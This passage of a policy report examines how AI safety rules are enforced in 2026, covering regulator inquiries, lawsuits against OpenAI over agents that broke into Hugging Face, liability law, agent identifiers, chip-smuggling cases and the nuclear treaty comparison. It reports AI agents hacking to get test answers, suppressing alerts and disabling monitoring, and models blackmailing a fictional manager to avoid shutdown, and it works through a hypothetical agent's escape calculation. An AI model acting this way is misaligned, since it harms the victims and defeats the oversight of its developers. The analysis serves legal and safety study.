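The United States has no federal AI safety law that an agency could enforce, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the research group that reviewed the Hugging Face attack. Infobae, an Argentine news site that draws on Axios and Reuters, reports that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

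The FTC has not charged anyone, but an inquiry can affect a company well before any ruling. Anthropic, which filed to list its shares on the day the demand for testimony became known, warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models. OpenAI says safety remains a priority and that it will cooperate constructively.

In most cases, the FTC can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for years, often 20. Breaking such an order costs more than $50,000 per violation.

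Two features of the inquiry could discourage the reporting and auditing that authorities also want. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which has told companies to report incidents immediately. A company may hesitate to do so if his agency is investigating it. Including METR in the inquiry may also worry other auditors, even if the FTC only wants METR's evidence.

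### The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53

The clearest accusation under an AI safety law has come from a nonprofit rather than an authority. The Midas Project, a self-described industry watchdog, claims that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the argument.

In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. It promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tiers would determine which safeguards OpenAI had to apply. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

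OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It did publish assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older policy does not assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents showed.

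The case depends on what OpenAI promised in its framework. If it promised only to assign tiers, it may have done so internally. If it also promised to publish them, the breach is easy to establish, because anyone can see that the published reports omit them. A regulator would not need to settle difficult questions about what the models can do, which is an advantage of making companies follow their own written rules.

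Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and that OpenAI had denied that one too. By early December, California's attorney general had not brought a case under SB 53 on either complaint. If he proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Public proof that OpenAI had ignored its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than that fine.

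### States that sue under older laws

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June, is much broader. The complaint runs to more than 80 pages and makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety, ignored warnings from experts and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits and a court order to end the practices.

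Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Corporate fines make shareholders pay for managers' decisions, a weakness that personal liability addresses. To win that claim, the state will have to show what Altman himself knew and did.

California has since requested a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This is a stronger measure than any AI safety law in the United States offers. It would also cover research inside the company, which the EU's power to withdraw products does not. To get the order, the state would have to persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to restrict a company before a trial has established any wrongdoing.

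A bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Separately, California was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November, after his office subpoenaed the company for information. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

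The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and accuses it of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. A public nuisance is an interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

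Bonta needs to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

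OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists steps OpenAI has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a disclosure framework. Bonta's office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem is unknown.

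Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Besides the 80 incidents, Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less, but they could also conclude that it is safer to disclose more, since the state presents OpenAI's alleged lack of openness as part of the offence.

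#### What the state wants from the court

California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly, give up the related profits and pay $2,500 per violation. The penalty would apply separately to each defendant. The two named so far are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls.

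The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation by each defendant, the penalty is $200,000 per defendant. If each Californian whom OpenAI misled counts as one, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting more than 240,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each.

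The nuisance claim is harder to predict. Courts developed this doctrine for things like blocked roads and foul smoke. In 2017, a California appeals court extended it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes although they knew it was poisonous. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the sale of opioid painkillers. OpenAI can argue that its agents did not harm the public as a whole, only particular organisations that can sue for themselves. The state argues that unsafe testing puts everyone who depends on the internet at risk. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state also claims OpenAI disrupted local organisations and services.

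#### Why SB 53 is not the basis of the suit

The state brought neither of its two claims under SB 53. It could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the ban on "unlawful" business practices lets it base a claim on the breach of another law. No such argument appears in the published accounts of the suit.

SB 53 would have been a weak basis for a case about Hugging Face because the incident fell below its reporting threshold. The law also doesn't provide for orders requiring a company to return profits or change how it tests its models. Its maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of the unfair competition law, but that older law can apply to far more violations.

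OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked California to close part of the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company proposed extending the law to models in training or evaluation. The proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would include the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not the thousands of notes that OpenAI's agents left on a public wiki.

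California also has a financial reason to be cautious. AI-related companies there raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of which went to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general still filed the suit, but the state's dependence on the industry may influence what it would accept in a settlement.

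### Costs imposed without a safety law

The two government decisions against Anthropic took effect much faster than any of these cases. They were not sanctions in the strict sense, because no authority had found that Anthropic broke a rule. They show what a government can do to a developer without a safety law.

The first grew out of Anthropic's refusal to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors.

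Anthropic sued, calling this illegal retaliation for its views on AI safety. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Whether or not the measures were legal, the government penalised a developer for insisting on limits to the use of its model. Other developers could conclude that they risk being penalised if they keep such limits.

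The second decision was the June export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to shut both models down for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses might not have been enough to comply, because American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

The argument for export controls is that they are fast. They exist to keep sensitive technology away from hostile states, and a government that believes a new model is dangerous in the wrong hands can restrict it within days, whereas California took four months to sue over Hugging Face. But export law governs who receives a technology, not whether its developer has tested it properly. It sets no safety standard that a company could meet to get the restriction lifted, and in this case American customers also lost access. By contrast, the European Commission must identify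 the rule a provider broke, present its findings and hear the provider's defence before it can impose a fine under the AI Act.

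## Who answers for an AI agent that acts without instructions?

A penalty can deter someone who is able to foresee a breach and avoid it. But an AI agent can do something illegal that no person ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. The law could penalise the people behind the agent anyway, make agents easier to trace to those people, or place duties on the agents themselves.

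### Hacking law and the missing intention

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. As Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known them, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to this law in its current form for such cases.

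In summer 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that under this law a person does the accessing and the agent is only a tool. Mike Masnick of Techdirt comments that the hard part is identifying that person. The user is an obvious candidate if they send an agent to a website that has barred it, but nobody sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

Lawyers have suggested ways around the problem. A law firm's alert, Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), points to a provision on reckless damage, which might apply to a company that switches off safeguards but leaves a network connection open. However, the provision covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such incidents no developer can claim ignorance of what its agents might do. But knowing that a product will sometimes cause harm is different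 from intending the harm. Car makers know that some of their cars will kill people, but the law doesn't treat those deaths as intentional.

### What a careful developer would owe

A victim can claim damages without proving criminal intent, but the outcome depends on the legal standard. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills in an environment cut off from the internet. The agent finds a flaw nobody knew about, escapes and breaks into a freight company, which loses $40 million. Before the test, the developer estimated the chance of such an accident at 1%, for an expected harm of $400,000. A second barrier would have cost $1 million and, by halving the chance, prevented only $200,000 of expected harm, so the developer reasonably left it out.

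| Standard | What the freight company must show | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer left out a reasonable precaution | Nothing |
| Product liability | The agent is a product and has a defect | Probably nothing |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did wrong while carrying out its task | $40 million, if the law treated agents like employees |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm | $40 million |

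Under negligence, the freight company's claim fails because the missing barrier was not worth its cost. Even if the barrier had been worth it, the developer would hold the evidence.

Product liability depends on the product, not the developer's conduct. For a faulty design, though, many American courts ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which raises the same question again. The freight company could argue that an agent that breaks its developer's written rules departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. Manufacturers are liable for such faults however careful they were. The developer would reply that every copy of the model is identical, so any fault is in the design. It would add that it had not sold or supplied the agent to anyone, and product liability generally requires a sale or supply.

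Under strict liability, the developer will run the test only if the test is worth more than $400,000 to it. It still won't buy the $1 million barrier, but it has a reason to look for a $50,000 measure that works equally well, even one that no victim's lawyer would have thought of.

Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* supports strict liability by comparing frontier AI development with blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. American law applies strict liability to these activities because they remain dangerous even when people take care. Before the hack, OpenAI had rules forbidding such conduct, had trained its models to follow them and had isolated the test. These precautions failed even though they were not obviously careless.

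Weil also considers vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for what employees do wrong in the course of their work. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resembled the bouncer at the door, since they were trying to get the high test score that OpenAI had asked for. An agent that pursued a goal of its own, picked up by accident in training, would resemble the bouncer who left his post. Vicarious liability would therefore not cover the cases that worry safety researchers most, while strict liability would cover both kinds of agent.

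Strict liability could discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities, because the tests benefit everyone but the developer would bear the whole cost of an accident. A separate legal duty to carry out the tests would limit this effect.

### Bills that would change the standard

Several American bills would change who pays, though not all of them would make the careful developer in the example liable. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that one of the act's grounds for liability is failure to take reasonable care, but the developer in the example did take such care.

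After a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend hacking law to agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would solve the problem of intent, and since July 2026 every frontier developer has had reason to know that agents can hack. But developers with reasonable safeguards would still not be liable.

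Bills in Rhode Island and New York go further. As Weil describes them, they would make the developer pay, however careful it was, when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable and no user or intermediary intended the act or was negligent. Under that rule, the freight company would recover its $40 million from the developer.

A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The bill does not address the question of fault.

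The EU has already extended product liability to software, including AI, through a directive that member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but only individuals can claim under it, so a company such as Hugging Face could not.

### When several companies are involved

Once a developer sells an agent, other people's decisions also shape what it does. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, proposes tracing responsibility through five layers of human choices, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The layers are the goal the system learns to pursue, its training, how a business deploys it, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. Suppose a shop gives a purchasing agent unlimited access to its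 bank account, and the agent orders $2 million of stock by mistake. The developer may have trained the agent badly, but the shop chose not to set a spending limit. A court could divide the loss between them if it can find out what each did.

A developer can try to shift the loss to its customers through its terms of service. A New York enforcement lawyer warned in November that such terms may not fully protect the makers of agents that mishandle users' money (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*). The terms also do not bind an outsider such as the freight company, which never agreed to them.

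Insurance has similar gaps. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a victim's cyber policy typically covers a break-in whoever or whatever carried it out. The liability policy of the company that ran the agent may not pay, because such policies generally require a wrongful act by the company itself. Strict liability would therefore need insurance that pays even when the company did nothing wrong. Weil would require this cover as soon as a developer starts using a model internally, since the July break-in arose from an internal test.

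### Did the agents follow instructions?

Officials in the Trump administration say developers are already responsible. According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, said in October about AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has also argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. The example above suggests he is too confident about product liability, at least for agents that escape from a test.

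FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own. He says reviews of the logs have shown that the systems were carrying out instructions, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. OpenAI, by contrast, says its models acted without human direction. Anthropic blamed a configuration error, according to Mondaq: it had told its models that their test environments were not connected to the internet, but some were.

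Both descriptions can be true, because a person can specify a goal without specifying how to reach it. OpenAI asked its agents for a high score on a hacking test. It did not ask them to break into Hugging Face, which its own rules forbade. Whether the break-in counts as following instructions matters a great deal under hacking law, which requires intent, but much less to the FTC, which can act against an unfair practice without proving that the company meant harm.

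The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. Ferguson once took this requirement very seriously. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson opposed a penalty against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and that the FTC later cancelled the penalty under his leadership. The two positions are compatible, since Rytr's users would have done the deceiving, while no user stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

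According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), a German court also held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

### Making agents traceable

None of these liability rules helps a victim who can't tell whose agent caused the damage. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines three ways to find out: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and others, develops the idea of identifiers. Each ID would belong to one running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as a registration number belongs to one aircraft and not to every Boeing 747.

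Suppose an agent is ordering goods from an online shop. The company that runs the agent attaches an ID to the request and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The shop checks the signature, sees which company is responsible and whom to contact if the agent malfunctions, and decides whether to deal with the agent. The company keeps a record of which customer the ID is linked to, and investigators can request that record if something goes wrong.

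The log then helps to decide who is liable. If it shows that the customer told the agent to steal, the customer is the obvious party to hold liable. If the customer asked for cheap stock and the agent chose to steal it, the developer and whoever set the agent's permissions come under scrutiny. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's reliance on logs to create a standard in practice, under which companies will need tamper-proof records of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits were in force.

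Logs are less useful for stopping an agent in time. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Capable agents have also interfered with the systems that monitor them, so a company should keep its logs where the agents cannot access them.

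The main objection to identifiers is that the most dangerous agents won't show one. A criminal who runs an open-weight model has no reason to attach an ID, and an agent that has escaped from a test may drop it. Developers could make dropping the ID harder by having their network equipment add it to all outgoing traffic. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but an agent without an ID can pretend to be a human visitor, and demanding proof of identity from everyone would burden millions of people to catch a few agents. Identifiers are therefore best suited to ordinary commerce, where companies want their agents to be trusted.

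Adoption has been partial and mostly voluntary. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, so a website can confirm where they come from. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months, but these rules do not apply yet. Neither the AI Act nor the California and New York laws on frontier developers require agents to carry an identifier. In Congress, the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

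### Can a penalty deter an agent?

Some legal scholars want the law to apply to AI agents directly. The threat of a penalty can deter an agent only if the agent expects the penalty, cares about it and can change its plans in response. A fine would not deter an agent that owns nothing. Deletion is poorly suited to a model that runs as thousands of copies, because the copy that broke the rule may have finished its task and stopped before anyone noticed.

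What an agent cares about also depends on its training. Weil notes that, on the available evidence, the July agents pursued only the answers to the test. A credible warning that cheating would cancel their score might have influenced them more than a threat of deletion, but that would be better test design and would not involve a court. Retraining an agent after it misbehaves is also a technical safeguard rather than a punishment.

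Threatening an AI agent can even provoke harm. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional manager who was about to shut them down. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice. But they are a reason to be cautious about using the threat of shutdown as a deterrent.

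### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers build agents that are loyal to their users only within the law and refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal borrows from the rules for human agents. An employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still responsible for it, which makes it harder for the boss to profit from crime by delegating it. Replacing the employee with software removes that check unless the software refuses illegal orders.

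O'Keefe and his co-authors would place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. The law would put pressure on people, for example by barring a government office from using agents that haven't passed tests of whether they obey the law. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on agents fearing punishment. Current models can read statutes and apply them to new situations, so nobody would need to translate the law into computer code first.

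Laws written for people may not fit AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, thousands of agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Many offences also depend on intent, which is difficult to establish for software. A court could infer an agent's purpose from its plans and actions, as it does with people, but a developer would need to know in advance which inferences the court would draw.

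A more basic difficulty is that developers cannot yet make agents obey reliably. OpenAI had already forbidden the kind of conduct that led to the break-in and had trained its models to avoid it. Adding the law to an agent's instructions gives courts and testers a clear standard, but it does not ensure that training will make the agent comply.

### Giving an agent something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider the possibility that training fails and an advanced AI has goals that conflict with ours. They argue that threats alone would give such a system no reason to cooperate. Its developer is already free to delete or retrain it at any time, even if it behaves well, so a threat to delete it for misconduct leaves it no worse off.

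A hypothetical agent expects its developer to retrain it next month, which would destroy everything it values, so obeying is worth 0 to it. An escape attempt has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 100. The attempt is therefore worth 10, and the agent will make it. In the earlier formula, the penalty F is zero however likely the agent is to be caught.

Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. If the agent could keep what it earned, and obeying became worth 20, it would no longer try to escape. It would also own something a court could take away. Salib and Goldstein expect many small trades to build cooperation, because either side can stop trading if the other cheats.

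The bargain holds only while the agent has a poor chance of winning a conflict. If its chance of escape rises from 10% to 30%, an attempt has an expected value of 30, and the agent will try again. The approach therefore offers the least protection against the most capable systems. It also assumes that an agent has stable goals over months or years, which developers can't currently verify. An agent could also use its property to become more powerful, for example by renting chips to run more copies of itself.

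## Can rules be enforced against foreign companies and states?

The main existing attempt to control AI development in another country is the American system of export controls on chips. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule still applies after a chip leaves the United States, so a Malaysian company that resells an American server to a Chinese buyer without a licence breaks American law, even if all its offices are in Malaysia. Export controls can also cover models, as with the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

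### How investigators catch chip smugglers

A smuggler usually names a customer in a country to which chips can be exported without a licence, then sends the chips on from there. In an alleged case described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, told suppliers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. One purchase order, for about $7.6 million, covered 27 servers with H100 chips, and a packing list shows they went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The export papers had looked valid when the servers left the United States, so investigators had to reconstruct the rest of the route from emails and bank records. Police arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, and no court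 has yet ruled on the charges.

Payments could also be traced in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that American authorities made public in December 2025. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that Hao Global, a small Texas company, ordered $55.6 million of hardware containing 2,400 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo, a large computer maker. According to court documents The Wire China found, another company had wired Hao Global the deposit two days before Hao Global paid Lenovo. Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting, or trying to export, chips worth at least $160 million. Workers for another defendant allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand,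 Sandkyan.

The largest case shows that a weak inspection is easy to fool. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors say three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. When Super Micro's auditors visited, the buyer showed them non-working replicas. The auditors counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a government inspection that December, a surveillance camera filmed a broker named Willy Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and then sticking them on the replicas.

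Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. The founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. An inspector who switched on a random sample of the servers and electronically verified the chips' identities would have been much harder to deceive than one who counted boxes.

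### What a violation costs

Large companies pay large fines because they have assets and want to keep doing business in the United States. Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to pay $140 million for selling $45.3 million worth of its products to a Chinese military university, according to Bacic (2025), in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* says that the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, received a civil penalty of $252 million for illegally shipping equipment worth $126 million (Fortune, 2026).

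The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows for a civil penalty of this kind. If a company makes a 40% profit on its sales, such a penalty makes an illegal sale unprofitable on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. But the penalty can come years after the sale. Cadence settled in July 2025 over sales that began in 2015.

Fines matter less to a small trading company, which may have few assets. Its owners mainly risk prison, for up to 20 years under the export control law, though actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

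### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how likely a smuggler is to be caught, because nobody knows how much smuggling there is. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chips in Lui's purchase order cost about $35,000 each if each server held the usual eight. At that price, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.9 billion, and 10,000 would be worth $350 million. The Hao Global, Super Micro and Lui cases together involve at least $970 million over several years, which would be a large share of the trade under the low estimate but a small fraction under the high one.

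Even one successful scheme can matter. At the same price, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s, which would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days under the earlier assumptions for training runs.

Chinese companies also have ways to use American chips without smuggling them into China. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* describes data centres in countries such as Malaysia that customers like Alibaba could use over the internet. Chinese-owned companies based in the United States have leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The November 2026 rule's licences for five transit countries and limits on remote access are meant to close such routes.

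### Have the controls worked?

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, on the same day that prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, which involved some of the same chips. The Commerce Department made this a rule in January 2026, reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In November Trump suggested that the more powerful Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Legal sales give buyers less reason to smuggle, but exporters learn from frequent changes that a ban may not last.

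Supporters of the controls can cite Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Smuggling is also evidence that the controls have an effect, because buyers would have little reason to accept the expense and risk of using false companies and relabelled boxes if they could get enough chips legally.

Critics reply that the effect is small and may not last. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only months, according to the estimates cited earlier. The controls have also given China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the policy a failure in 2025, though his company loses sales because of it.

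Both readings are compatible with a delay of some months, and no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. As a way to make AI safer, the controls have a more basic limitation. In Shavell's terms, they work by prevention rather than by the threat of a penalty. A Chinese developer can't get chips by testing its models more carefully, so the controls give it no reason to do so.

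### From foreign companies to foreign states

A regulator can penalise a foreign company only through something within its reach, such as assets, customers, suppliers or staff. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet, had little within reach of European regulators. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and noted that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct. The authority said it was considering whether to hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Clearview said that it had no customers in the EU and that EU law did not apply to it.

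Another government can help enforce the rules if it is willing. Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. Singapore is running its own investigation of Super Micro. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* (2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November that the company had offered only limited cooperation. Super Micro disputes this.

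If a government itself breaks a rule, there is usually no higher authority to turn to. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. A government may also believe that falling behind in AI would leave it militarily defenceless, and so see much more to gain from cheating than any company could make in profit.

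Punishing a large state also invites retaliation. In October 2025, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing again threatened countermeasures over the chip rule of November 2026. Asked that day how hard to press China, Trump replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

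The probability p in the formula for the expected penalty therefore has to include the chance that other governments will carry out a punishment that also hurts them. If they have a 90% chance of detecting a breach but only a 30% chance of agreeing to act on it, p is 27%. Better inspection could raise p to 30% at most.

### What the nuclear treaty achieved

The best-known system for checking on states is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. If the agency's board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, the board refers the case to the UN Security Council.

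In South Africa, the declarations and inspections worked well. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. After the government revealed the programme in 1993, inspectors used old operating records to work out how much weapons-grade uranium its enrichment plant had produced, and compared this with the remaining stock. They found no sign that any was missing. But South Africa had already decided to disarm and wanted to prove it, so the case shows little about how to deal with a state that refuses.

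In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea denied access and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council only urged the country to reconsider. The Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Monitoring uncovered the violation early, but the system failed because of how governments responded.

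AI would make several of the steps harder.

| Step | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
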